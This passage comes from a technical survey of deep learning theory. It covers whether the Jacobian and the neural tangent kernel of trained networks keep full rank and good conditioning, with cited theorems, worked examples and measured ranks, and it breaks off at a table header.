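One obstacle was that many proofs relied on a single layer's outputs. If only the output weights change, J is the n-by-m matrix of hidden outputs, which can have rank n only if m ≥ n. But for a weight between two hidden layers, the derivative is the output of the unit before it times the sensitivity of the network's output to the unit after it. If those layers have widths m₁ and m₂, each row of J contains m₁m₂ such products. Independent rows then require only m₁m₂ ≥ n, and two layers of about √n units each can be enough.

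Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, turned this count into a theorem. They consider deep networks with smooth activations and standard random weights, in which no layer is much wider than the one before it. The inputs are independent draws from a distribution without heavy tails, such as a Gaussian. The smallest eigenvalue of K is then very likely to be at least of order m₁m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the widths of the last two hidden layers. This growth is partly due to scale, because the networks' outputs also grow with width.

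The proof uses only the weights between those two layers. Once the weights are fixed, the rows of J are independent because the inputs are. However, the rows share a large average, which makes the usual random-matrix theorems hard to apply. Bombari and colleagues subtract the averages in three stages, show that this hardly changes the smallest eigenvalue, and then apply a random-matrix bound to the remaining matrix.

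Their phrase "minimum over-parameterization" needs some care, because the theorem requires m₁m₂ to grow faster than n(ln n)⁸. At n = 50,000 the logarithmic factor alone is about 190 million, so we can conclude little from the theorem about networks of practical size. But in a simulation with up to 3,000 Gaussian inputs, the smallest eigenvalue grew as predicted at ordinary widths, which suggests that most of this factor is an artifact of the proof.

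The limit on layer widths also caps p at a constant multiple of d². Bombari and colleagues point out that MNIST has n = 60,000 images and d² = 614,656, so d² is about ten times n. But a classifier with ten outputs has N = 600,000 equations, which is only slightly less than d².

Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, dropped the assumption of random inputs. They require only that the inputs have length 1 and are δ-separated, meaning that each input x is at least a distance δ from both y and −y for every other input y. They also review earlier results, including theorems by Nguyen and colleagues (2021) and Montanari and Zhong (2022). For deep networks with smooth activations, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026), in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, obtained a sharper bound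 at initialisation, which depends on λ₁, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel of the first layer's outputs.

The table leaves out constants and, except where shown, logarithmic factors.

| Result | Network | Inputs | Size required | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | No two parallel | Width n⁶ | Training fits the data |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | One hidden layer, smooth | Random on a sphere, n at most of order d² | p of order n² | Training fits the data |
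| Nguyen and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | Random, d at least of order log n | One layer of width n | Version 2 |
| Montanari and Zhong | One hidden layer | Random on a sphere, d at least √n | p of order n | Version 2 |
| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, smooth, narrowing | Random, d at least √n | p above n(ln n)⁸ | Version 2 |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | Any δ-separated inputs | Width nd³/δ² at most | Smallest eigenvalue of K at least δ²/d³ |
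| Tsipory and colleagues | Deep, smooth | λ₁ above zero | Every layer of width n/λ₁ | Version 2 |
| Chen and Moore | Deep, smooth and increasing | Linearly independent | Width at least d, with d ≥ n | Version 1 |

### Building a perfect fit by hand

Linearly independent inputs are a much stronger assumption than δ-separated ones, but they allow a proof with no randomness in the weights. They ensure that J has full row rank whenever all the weight matrices after the first do. Chen and Moore also show how to write down a perfect fit without any training. Their construction applies when all hidden layers are as wide as the input and the activation is an invertible function with positive values, such as softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is a smoothed ReLU. It works backwards from the labels:

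1. Fix full-rank weights for all the layers between the first and the last, and positive weights of full rank for the output layer.
2. Choose an output offset and find positive values for the last hidden layer that produce the right labels.
3. Apply the inverse of the activation, then the inverse of that layer's weight matrix, and choose the layer's offsets so that the values required of the layer before are positive too.
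4. Repeat until the first hidden layer, then solve for its weights by linear regression.

A network with one hidden layer of three softplus units, which adds up their outputs and subtracts 3, can exactly fit the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) with labels 0 and 1. It does so if every unit outputs 1 for the first input and 4/3 for the second. Inverting softplus shows that each unit must then receive the values 0.54 and 1.03 (rounded), which the weights (0.54, 1.03, 0) produce. Weights that produce the required values exist for all labels because the two input vectors are linearly independent.

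For activations that are invertible only over part of their range, such as ReLU, a variant first squeezes the data into that part and undoes the squeezing in the next layer.

Linearly independent training inputs are sufficient for a full-rank J but not necessary. Chen and Moore consider a single adjustable layer followed by a fixed nonlinear function. They prove that some choice of this function gives J full row rank whenever the layer sends no two training inputs to the same point. The function must be complicated enough to make up for the dependence among the inputs. The theorems that allow n to be much larger than d also rely on J having full rank without linearly independent inputs.

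### Why extra layers can cost rank

Each added layer brings another weight matrix that can lose rank and more units that can become inactive. The simplest case is a chain with one unit per layer and no activation function, f(x) = w₁w₂…w_L x, trained on one example with x = 1. The derivative with respect to each weight is the product of all the others, so J is zero exactly when at least two weights are zero. With two layers this happens only at the origin, but with ten layers it happens on 45 sets, one for each pair of weights.

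Random weights almost never land on these sets, but they get close. If the ten weights are standard Gaussians, a typical derivative is a product of nine of them and is about 0.003 in size.

By contrast, *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (Agarwal, Awasthi and Kale, 2020) proves that the condition number of the infinite-width tangent kernel tends to 1 exponentially fast as layers are added. The proof assumes that inputs have length 1 and dot products between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, and that the activation function is shifted and scaled so that its output has mean 0 and variance 1 when its input is a standard Gaussian. This result establishes version 4, but only in the limit of infinite width.

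The shift matters because ordinary ReLU outputs are never negative, which makes any two inputs look more alike after each layer. At infinite width, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of 0.87 between their hidden outputs after ten ReLU layers. With the normalised ReLU, ten layers instead reduce a cosine of 0.9 to about 0.3. Once all the cosines are close to zero, the kernel is close to a multiple of the identity. The guarantee can require very deep networks. For 1,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, the bound ensures that K has a condition number of at most 2 once the network has about 180 layers.

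These findings are compatible, because Chen and Moore consider every parameter setting at a finite width, while Agarwal and colleagues consider typical random weights at infinite width with an activation chosen to keep signals at a steady size. An almost perfectly conditioned kernel is close to a multiple of the identity, so it represents every pair of different inputs as unrelated. In the kernel regime, a very deep network of this kind therefore fits any training labels quickly but learns almost nothing about new inputs. Agarwal and colleagues use the same theorem to show that functions computed by very deep random networks are hard to learn.

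### Skip connections and normalisation

*Theoretical characterisation of the Gauss-Newton conditioning in Neural Networks* (Zhao, Singh and Lucchi, 2024) studies conditioning at finite width through the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀJ/n, whose nonzero eigenvalues are those of K divided by n. It reports the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest nonzero one, which equals the squared condition number of J only if J has full row rank. In linear networks, where J often cannot have full row rank, this ratio grew roughly as the square of the depth at fixed width. Widening the layers in proportion to the depth limited this growth.

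A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. In the simplest case, where the layers' singular vectors line up, this adds a constant to each singular value of the layer's weight matrix. If those values range from 0.1 to 2, the ratio of the largest to the smallest is 20. A skip connection of strength 1 shifts the range to 1.1 to 3, which lowers the ratio to about 2.7. The bounds multiply these ratios across layers, so the benefit grows quickly with depth. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, also lowered the ratio in a linear network on 1,000 small grey images.

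In *On skip connections and normalisation layers in deep optimisation*, MacDonald, Valmadre and colleagues (2022) connect this effect to training speed. The derivative of the output with respect to an early weight contains the input-output Jacobians of all the later layers as factors, so keeping the singular values of these Jacobians away from zero helps keep those of J away from zero. The researchers used their measurements of these layer Jacobians to predict that simple changes to residual networks would speed up training. Results on four image datasets, including ImageNet, were consistent with this prediction.

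Theory is less clear about whether skip connections reduce the width a proof needs. MacDonald and colleagues recount that one early analysis required width exponential in depth for plain networks but only polynomial in depth for residual ones. A later analysis showed that polynomial width is enough for both.

Extra width can worsen the measured ratio. Zhao and colleagues found that the ratio rose with width on 500 MNIST images, in networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant. Their measure ignores zero eigenvalues, so the ratio can rise when a wider network turns a zero eigenvalue into a small positive one, even though this increases the rank of J.

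### Do wider networks have better-conditioned minima?

*The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way width can help. A wide network can contain several copies of one hidden unit, with the unit's original outgoing weight divided among them, and still compute the same function. Dividing the weight evenly among c copies reduces the curvature of the loss for the incoming weights by a factor of c and increases the curvature for the outgoing weights by the same factor.

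Suppose a unit has one incoming weight with curvature 9 and one outgoing weight with curvature 1, a ratio of 9, and the two weights do not interact. With three copies of the unit, both curvatures become 3 and the ratio falls to 1. With nine copies, the curvatures become 1 and 9, and the ratio is 9 again. So some number of copies works best for each unit, and a wide network has room for many combinations of these numbers.

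Copying also adds flat directions, which Sareen and colleagues leave out of the condition number. In their main experiments, networks of 8 to 64 units per layer learned to imitate a network of width 8. Wider networks reached better-conditioned minima in fewer steps. The same trends appeared in convolutional networks, transformers and networks trained directly on data. The theorem shows only that such minima exist, not that gradient descent finds them.

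This is weak support for the well-conditioning hypothesis, because copying units cannot add rank to J. The derivatives for the copies are combinations of the derivatives in the small network. At such a minimum, the rank of J is therefore at most the number of parameters in the small network, however wide the large one is. If the small network has fewer than N parameters, J does not have full row rank there, and version 1 fails at exactly the minima whose nonzero eigenvalues look best. (Sareen and colleagues call a network overparameterised if it is wider than the target function requires, not if p exceeds N.)

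### Are the gradients of different outputs independent?

Qi (2026), in *Conjugate Learning Theory*, comes closest to proving version 4 at finite width. The theorem assumes that at random initialisation, the gradients of the network's different outputs are approximately independent and have equal length. Under this assumption, the condition number of the k-by-k block of K for a single example tends to 1 as p grows. The result covers only the ten class scores of one image, whereas the full matrix K also compares outputs for different images.

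The assumption is too strong even for that block. For ten outputs and 1.2 million parameters, Qi's formula limits the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest to about 1.07. In a ReLU network of that size with one hidden layer of 512 units, about 256 units are active on a given image. The gradients of two class scores with respect to the hidden weights share the image and the active units, and differ only in their 256 random output weights. Their typical cosine is therefore about 1/√256, or 0.06, compared with about 0.001 for independent random vectors with 1.2 million entries. With standard initial weights, the network's eigenvalue ratio is nearly 2.

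That is still good conditioning, and the cosines shrink as the layer gets wider. But independence between examples fails at any width. This is why J had a condition number of about 14 in the example with 1,000 perpendicular inputs, where the cosine between two rows tends to 0.16. Rows for similar images have much larger cosines. Qi calls the assumption an idealised simplification, and the theorem does not extend it to the whole of K.

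### What defeats the theorems

Near-duplicate inputs limit the smallest eigenvalue of K, however wide the network is. For two inputs of length 1 at a small distance δ, the infinite-width ReLU kernel has a smallest eigenvalue of about δ/(2π), or 0.0016 when δ = 0.01. Adding more examples cannot raise it, so one such pair limits the smallest eigenvalue for the whole training set. ReLU networks separate near-duplicates better than a linear model, where the eigenvalue is about δ²/2, or 0.00005, because a fraction of the ReLU units proportional to δ is active for only one of the two inputs. With a smooth activation, the rows of J change smoothly with the input, and the eigenvalue again shrinks in proportion to δ².

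The proven lower bounds are far below this ceiling. According to *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias* (2023), earlier proofs gave a bound of order δ/n² for δ-separated inputs. With 50,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, that is 4 × 10⁻¹², up to a constant factor. Karhadkar and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the input dimension d instead of n. It is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ for inputs in three dimensions, but about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for inputs with 3,072 coordinates, which is weaker than the earlier bound.

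Low-dimensional data cause the same problem, because many points in few dimensions must lie close together. Karhadkar and colleagues analyse this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and a network with one hidden ReLU layer. The table shows the results of their formulas for n = 50,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Input dimension d | Smallest eigenvalue of K, upper bound | Smallest eigenvalue of K, lower bound | Hidden weights required |
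|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00002 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.013 | 3.8 million |
| 101 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 77,000 |

The smallest eigenvalue stays at a constant level only if d grows at least as fast as log n. Photographs have thousands of coordinates, but neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so the effective d may be much lower than the pixel count.

Narrow layers are a problem for deep networks even when p is large. Karhadkar and colleagues extend their theorem to deep ReLU networks only if the last hidden layer is at least about 2^L log n units wide, where L is the depth. At a depth of 20, 2^L is about a million. Bombari and colleagues have a milder bound, which requires the width of the last hidden layer to grow at least as fast as some small power of n.

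One danger in a narrow ReLU network is that all the units in a layer can be inactive on the same input, which makes that input's row of J zero. In a random network with 20 hidden layers of 5 units each and no offsets, the probability of this for a given input is about 47%. With 50 units per layer, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

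## Does good conditioning last through training?

Version 3 holds only if good conditioning at a random initialisation lasts throughout training. It does in extremely wide networks, because J hardly changes. There is much less evidence that it lasts when a network learns features, because J then changes.

### Why J barely moves in a wide network

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, use the network's second derivatives to explain why J stays nearly constant. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of one training output with respect to the parameters. If H stretches no vector by more than a factor ε, then moving the parameters a distance R changes that output's row of J by at most εR.

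One example is a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vᵢσ(wᵢ · x), where the output weights vᵢ are fixed at +1 or −1, the activation σ is smooth and the input x has length 1. Each of the m hidden units contributes about 1/m to the squared length of the Jacobian row, so the row's length does not depend on the width. But H, the matrix of second derivatives, only links weights of the same unit, so it splits into m blocks, each with norm at most max|σ″|/√m. The norm of H is that of its largest block, so it shrinks like 1/√m as the width grows.

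With tanh units, |σ″| is at most 0.77 and a row of J has length about 0.68. At width 10,000, moving the parameters a distance of 1 changes the row by at most 0.0077, or about 1% of its length. At width 100, the limit is about 11%. Liu and colleagues prove the same 1/√m scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activations and a linear output layer. In their result, m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

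Liu and colleagues reject the common explanation that the parameters of a wide network barely move. Each weight in the one-layer network moves by only about 1/√m, but there are so many weights that the total distance stays of order 1 at any width. That distance could not be much shorter, because correcting an output error of 1 with a gradient of length 0.68 takes a distance of about 1.5.

The important result for version 3 is that the smallest eigenvalue of K also changes by only about 1/√m in a ball of fixed radius, which Liu and colleagues showed in their paper on the PL* condition. A positive bound at initialisation therefore lasts through training if the network is wide enough, but the required width can be impractically large. If the initial errors are about 1 per example, a direct version of the argument guarantees that the smallest singular value stays above c/2 once m exceeds about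 9n²/c⁴ for tanh units. With 50,000 examples and c² = 0.2, that is roughly 600 billion hidden units. Sharper proofs need fewer, but the kernel-regime guarantee is still far from applying to ordinary networks.

### Wide networks in which J still moves

Width alone does not make J constant. Suppose a wide network f passes its output through a nonlinear function φ. By the chain rule, each example's row of J is then φ′(f) times the gradient of f. Training must move f from its random initial value to one that fits the label, so φ′(f) usually changes by an amount that does not shrink as the network gets wider.

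Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 one-dimensional inputs in three classes and widths from 30 to a million. They trained a network with a softmax output, which turns class scores into probabilities, and followed two kernels during the same training run. The kernel of the raw scores became nearly constant as the width grew, while the kernel of the probabilities changed substantially at every width. (The probabilities for each example always sum to 1, so their rows of J sum to zero and J cannot have full row rank. For a classifier, the hypothesis only makes sense for the raw scores.)

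A narrow layer between wide ones has a similar effect. If the narrow layer has a single unit, every unit in the next layer depends on that unit's output, so one parameter change can affect them all, and their second derivatives add up instead of staying in separate blocks. For one such network, with quadratic activations, Liu and colleagues prove that H is very likely to stay above a positive constant as the other layers become infinitely wide. In experiments with wide layers of 10,000 units and narrow layers of 3 to 1,000, the relative change in K fell roughly as one over the square root of the narrow layer's width.

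Conditioning need not fail in these networks, since version 3 does not require J to stay constant.

### The assumption in the feature-learning regime

*Feature Learning Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) describes the convergence of gradient descent as well understood in the kernel regime, where J is constant, and much less so when the kernel evolves. Theorists usually study the second case under the maximal update parameterisation (μP), which scales each layer's initial weights and learning rate with the width so that the hidden units' outputs still change substantially during training even in an infinitely wide network.

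Whittle and colleagues develop a theory of such networks, with one output and smooth activations. They assume that every singular value of J lies between two positive constants, c and C, along the whole gradient-flow path and around every perfect fit.

Whittle and colleagues start from known results on μP, under which K at random initialisation approaches a fixed matrix with positive eigenvalues as the width grows. Singular values vary continuously with the parameters, so the bounds also hold in some neighbourhood of the starting point. They then rely on the stability of the training path to extend the bounds to the perfect fits.

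The last step is weak because continuity does not determine how large the neighbourhood is. In the kernel regime, extra width makes J change more slowly, so the neighbourhood eventually covers the whole path. Under μP, J changes substantially at any width, so extra width does not help in the same way. In the two-parameter model θ₁θ₂x, for instance, the path from (1, −1) starts well conditioned, but K then falls towards zero. Whittle and colleagues list a rigorous verification of their assumption as an open problem.

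Taken literally, the assumption also fails for any network that can fit the data perfectly without two of its hidden units. If those two units have the same incoming weights, and outgoing weights t and −t, their contributions cancel and the fit stays perfect for every t. But the derivatives with respect to their incoming weights grow in proportion to t, so no single C works for all the perfect fits. The assumption is more plausible if it applies only to the path and the perfect fits near its end.

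### What Whittle and colleagues measured

Whittle and colleagues checked the assumption on a toy problem. They trained μP networks with two hidden layers of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, on 16 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1. The labels were sin(πx/2) plus a little noise. They used full-batch gradient descent without a weight penalty, with several random seeds and widths of 64, 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384. They recorded the largest and smallest eigenvalues of K at every epoch.

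The smallest eigenvalue stayed above zero throughout training and rose to a stable maximum, behaving similarly across widths. The largest eigenvalue stayed finite and stabilised as the width increased, and the loss fell steadily. So J did not lose rank during training, and its smallest singular value increased.

This evidence is encouraging but very limited, and Whittle and colleagues call it preliminary. The problem has only N = 16 equations. Even the smallest network has about 4,200 weights, or 260 per equation, and the largest has about 268 million, or 17 million per equation. By contrast, the networks that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels had about three parameters per equation. The paper also shows the eigenvalues only as curves and doesn't state the smallest value in the text. Its size matters because smooth networks respond almost identically to neighbouring points on a line, so the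 smallest eigenvalue of K could be positive and still many orders of magnitude below the largest.

### Why a vanishing weight penalty can still change the fit

Whittle and colleagues use their assumption to study weight penalties. In the kernel regime, adding a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² and letting λ shrink to zero gives the perfect fit closest to the initial parameters θ₀. Gradient descent without a penalty reaches the same solution. They prove that in the feature-learning regime the two methods generally reach different solutions, even as λ shrinks to zero.

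Once the network fits the data, the gradient of the training loss vanishes and only the penalty remains, pulling the parameters straight back towards θ₀. If J never changed during training, this pull is perpendicular to the surface of perfect fits, so following it raises the training loss, whose gradient then opposes the movement. If J changed, the path to the fit was curved, and the pull usually has a component along the surface, which the training loss does not oppose. A smaller λ slows the resulting drift but does not change where it ends.

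We can calculate the size of the effect in the small model from earlier, with weights wᵢ = uᵢ² − c², input (1, 2) and label 5. Both uᵢ start at c = 1.

| Training | Final weights (w₁, w₂) | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, no penalty | (0.77, 2.12) | 0.77 |
| Vanishing penalty on distance from the start | (0.64, 2.18) | 0.64 |
| Vanishing penalty on distance from the origin | (−1.00, 3.00) | −1.00 |

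This model satisfies the assumption. Its perfect fits form the ellipse u₁² + 2u₂² = 8. J has only one singular value, which lies between 5.7 and 8 on the ellipse and rises from 4.5 to 7.5 along the gradient-flow path. All three procedures fit the label, but good conditioning does not make their predictions agree.

As an alternative, Whittle and colleagues propose penalising the squared length of the training path. Under exact gradient flow, this leaves the path unchanged and stops training earlier. They compared this penalty with the two standard ones by fine-tuning two pretrained networks, one to estimate ages from photographs of faces and the other to predict review scores from text. Strong standard penalties sharply increased test error, while a strong path-length penalty increased it only mildly. With weak penalties and early stopping, all methods performed about equally well. The drift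 is not always harmful, and Whittle and colleagues connect it to cases where weight penalties cause a network to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

### Independent features and collapsed features

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) study infinitely wide μP networks with smooth activations in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*. They prove that, for almost all sets of distinct training inputs, the inputs' feature vectors (the outputs of a hidden layer on each input) stay linearly independent during training, even as they move far from their initial values. This is weaker than version 3, but the proof doesn't assume anything about J.

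In a network with one output, the features of the last hidden layer are the derivatives of the output with respect to the output weights, so they form a block of columns of J. If they are independent, J has full row rank. However, the theorem gives no lower bound on the singular values. It shows only that training reaches a perfect fit if it converges, and full rank alone does not guarantee convergence. Chen and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10. Under μP, the smallest eigenvalue of the first layer's matrix of feature dot products did not vanish as the width grew.

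Weight decay, a penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector, can have the opposite effect on the last layer. In *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) study networks that end in at least two linear layers. Neural collapse means that training examples of the same class come to have nearly the same last-layer features, and the average features of different classes become perpendicular. Jacot and colleagues prove the first part for gradient descent when the first hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, no later layer is wider than the one before it, and the initial weights are suitably scaled. An early phase of the proof relies on a PL-type inequality in a ball around the starting point, so something close to version 3 holds for these networks until the loss is small.

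They also prove that the last weight matrix and the matrix of class averages have a bounded condition number, provided that training ends near the best penalised solution or remains stable at a large learning rate. Weight decay balances the linear layers, so they have equal condition numbers, which multiply to give the condition number of their product. If the product has a condition number of 100, each layer has a condition number of 10 when there are two layers, and about 1.6 when there are ten. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the conditioning of the class averages improved with each added linear layer.

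This result concerns features rather than J, and its condition number excludes zero singular values. After complete collapse on CIFAR-10, the 50,000 training images share ten different feature vectors, so the block of J for the output weights has 500,000 rows but rank at most 100. J could still have full row rank through the weights of earlier layers, but the argument from independent last-layer features no longer works. The two theorems don't contradict each other, because Chen and colleagues consider training without weight decay.

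For the smallest singular value of J along the training path, the evidence stands as follows.

| Setting | Status of the lower bound |
|---|---|
| Kernel regime, linear output, very large width | Proved |
| Narrowing networks with a first layer at least n wide and special initial weights | PL-type inequality proved until the loss is small |
| Infinitely wide μP networks | Full row rank proved, but no bound c |
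| μP networks on 16 points | Measured |
| Feature-learning networks on ordinary datasets | Assumed |

### The largest singular value grows

The condition number can get worse even if the smallest singular value stays the same, because training tends to increase the largest one. Researchers usually track this increase through the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For squared loss at a perfect fit, the sharpness equals the square of the largest singular value of J.

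At a learning rate η, the error along an axis with singular value σ grows at every step if σ² exceeds 2/η. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent nevertheless raises the sharpness of networks to about 2/η, where it hovers while the loss keeps falling unevenly. They named this the edge of stability.

Sharpness rises even without large steps. In *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment*, Lowell and Kastner (2024) trained 368 networks, each with six layers of width 512, using a solver that follows gradient flow closely, and the sharpness still rose. The training sets ranged from 60 to 7,500 examples of images, heart recordings and sentences. Lowell and Kastner attribute the rise to alignment between the matrices that describe how a change in one layer affects the next, which are factors in the entries of J. During training, the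 direction that one layer amplifies most comes to match the direction that the next layer amplifies most. For example, if two such matrices each have singular values of 3 and 1, their product has singular values of 9 and 1 when their strong directions match, but 3 and 3 when each one's strong direction meets the other's weak direction. Peak alignment grew with the size of the training set, roughly as a power law.

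Suppose the smallest singular value of J stays at 1 while the square of the largest rises from 100 to 20,000. The condition number then rises from 10 to 141. Version 3 still holds, and so does its guarantee for gradient flow, which depends only on the smallest singular value. But the largest stable learning rate falls from 0.02 to 0.0001. At the largest stable rate, cutting the error along the weakest axis to about a third takes 10,000 steps instead of 50. However, the learning rate caps the largest singular value, which makes the upper bound C in Whittle and colleagues' assumption more believable than the lower bound c.

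Training also aligns K with the labels. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measure this alignment by yᵀKy / (‖y‖²‖K‖), where y is the list of labels and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared eigenvalues. They trained a four-layer network and a small vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Alignment rose during training, and higher learning rates led to higher final alignment at the same training loss. Most of the gains came while the sharpness was falling. In one case, the four-layer network's alignment rose by 0.029 over six steps as the sharpness fell, then dropped by 0.021 over the next 15 steps as the sharpness rose again.

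High alignment is incompatible with version 4. A perfectly conditioned K is a multiple of the identity, and with 2,000 examples its alignment is only 1/√2,000, or about 0.02. Even an alignment of 0.5 requires J to have a condition number of at least 5, and an alignment of 1 requires K to have rank one.

Alignment also makes a low training loss weaker evidence for version 3, because the network fits the labels mainly along its strong axes. Suppose K stays fixed, 99% of the initial squared error lies along eigenvectors of K with eigenvalues of at least 1, and the rest lies along eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of 0.0001. Gradient flow removes about 99% of the loss within five units of time, but the remaining error takes thousands more units to shrink noticeably. Random labels are a harder test of conditioning, because at the start of training they are spread evenly over all the eigenvectors,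 including the weakest.

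## What ranks and singular values have been measured in trained networks?

Researchers can also compute J and its singular values for a trained network. Few have done so, and many of their experiments have more equations than parameters, so J could not have had full row rank however the network was trained.

### How to measure the rank of a large Jacobian

The numerical rank of a matrix is clear-cut if its spectrum has a wide gap. In layer 2 of the baseline ReLU networks in *Flat oceans*, the smallest singular value above the threshold was at least 16 million times the next one, so any sensible threshold gives the same rank. In one measurement of layer 3, the ratio was only 2.1, so the rank there depends on the choice of threshold.

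The numerical rank of J can depend heavily on the threshold. The same paper gives eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton matrix 2JᵀJ/n for networks with p = 25,418 parameters after long training. About a sixth were zero to within rounding, 54% were below 10⁻⁸ and 95% were below 10⁻⁴, so the rank is about 83%, 46% or 5% of p, depending on which cutoff is used.

Computing with K instead of J loses information about small singular values. A singular value of J that is a billion times smaller than the largest becomes an eigenvalue of K that is 10¹⁸ times smaller than the largest, which is below the rounding error of about one part in 10¹⁶. Such a direction therefore looks the same as a null one in a plot of K's eigenvalues.

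The other obstacle is the size of J. For the network with one hidden layer of 512 units on CIFAR-10, storing its roughly 600 billion entries takes about 4.8 terabytes. Researchers usually sketch a matrix this large by multiplying it by a modest number of random parameter vectors. The results approximately span the output directions in which J acts most strongly. Sketching estimates the largest singular values well, but the hypothesis concerns the smallest one, and showing full row rank this way takes at least N random vectors. *Flat oceans* used up to 8,192 random vectors for layer 2 of a network of width 512. All 8,192 singular values were above the threshold, so the rank is at least 8,192, but it could be much higher.

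A large null space is not evidence against full row rank, which fails only if the rank of J is below N. When p exceeds N, at least p − N parameter directions are null, meaning that they leave the training outputs unchanged to first order. In the CIFAR-10 example, these directions would make up 59% of p even if J had full row rank. *Flat oceans* gives a similar count for one late layer of a vision transformer. The layer has 2,362,368 parameters, while 10,000 images with 45 outputs each impose 450,000 equations, so at least 81% of the layer's directions are null.

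### Exact ranks of linear and ReLU networks

For a network without nonlinearities, whose layers multiply out to a single k-by-d matrix (d is the number of inputs), the rank of J has an exact formula. If the narrowest layer has q units, counting the inputs and outputs as layers, the matrix has rank at most q. The matrices of rank q form a set of dimension

q(d + k − q).

This is the rank of J at typical weights, provided the training inputs span all d dimensions. With 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 3 hidden units, the rank is 3 × 17 = 51. With 10 or more hidden units, it is 100, however many parameters the network has.

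In 2021, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann derived formulas for the rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For squared loss, the Hessian is the sum of a Gauss-Newton part, which has the same rank as J, and a part weighted by the current errors. With one hidden layer of width m, the error part has rank 2ms, where s is the rank of the d-by-k matrix that sums each input times its error. At a random start with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 1,000 hidden units, s is usually 10. The error part then has rank 20,000, which is the number of parameters, while J has rank 100. The error part vanishes at a perfect fit, so the Hessian has the same rank as J only there.

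The rank of J has a much higher limit in ReLU networks. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and offset by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Each hidden unit therefore contributes one null direction, so with h hidden units the rank is at most p − h. Full row rank then requires at least N + h parameters, which is only slightly more than N in most networks. Grigsby and colleagues define the functional dimension at a parameter setting as the largest rank J can have there on any finite set of inputs. This dimension equals p − h at some settings and is lower at others.

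The ranks measured in trained networks are well below this limit. *Flat oceans* reports results for three ReLU networks, each with 25,418 parameters and 192 hidden units, so the limit was 25,226. Once their training error had fallen to 0.1%, their measured ranks on 10,000 images were between 21,594 and 22,197. Each network therefore had between 3,221 and 3,824 null directions, and rescaling accounts for only 192 of them.

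### Where the other null directions come from

In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann look for parameter changes that leave a network's outputs on a dataset unchanged over a finite distance, not only to first order. Their baseline network has three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units each and ten outputs. Its inputs are the top 256 principal components of MNIST digits. They trained it on all 60,000 training images for 500 epochs with squared loss and Adam, then measured J one layer at a time on 10,000 of them.

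They trace a layer's null directions to three causes:

- **Unused features.** If some combination of the layer's inputs is zero on every image, the weights that multiply it have no effect.
- **Ignored units.** If a change in some combination of the layer's units never reaches the output, the weights that produce the change have no effect either. The simplest case is a dead unit, which is inactive on every image.
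- **Missing pairings.** A feature may occur only on images where a particular unit is switched off, even though both matter on other images.

In the third layer of one baseline network, at 0.1% training error, 8,174 of the 16,512 directions were null, or about half. Two units in the previous layer were dead, so two input features were always zero, which gave 2 × 128 = 256 null directions. The third layer itself had 21 dead units, each with 127 remaining input weights, which added 2,667. Missing pairings contributed the other 5,251.

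Most missing pairings came from units that were active on few images. A unit in layer 2 or 3 has 129 incoming parameters, which are constrained only by the images on which it is active. If it is active on 50 images, at least 79 directions in its parameter space are unconstrained. Unconstrained directions within single units explained at least 99.8% of the missing pairings in layer 2 and at least 92.7% in layer 3.

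Between 0.1% training error and a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴, which Lanzillotta and Hofmann count as interpolation, null directions made up 16% to 64% of the parameters in layers 2 and 3. Unused features alone never accounted for more than 7%. By epoch 500, the average share of null directions had risen to 63% in layer 2 and 91% in layer 3. More than a third of the units in layer 2 and more than half of those in layer 3 were then dead or nearly dead. More than 99% of the earlier null space, measured by average squared overlap, was still null at the end, so training mostly added new null directions while keeping the old ones.

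Adding another 10,000 training images at epoch 500 doubled the number of equations but removed only 4% to 6% of the null directions in layer 2 and about 1% in layer 3, so the null directions were not just a result of measuring on too few images.

The table shows how rank varied with width. The ranks are calculated from the paper's average null shares on 10,000 images, where the maximum possible rank is 100,000.

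| Width | Parameters per layer | Layer 2, at 0.1% training error | Layer 2, epoch 500 | Layer 3, at 0.1% training error | Layer 3, epoch 500 |
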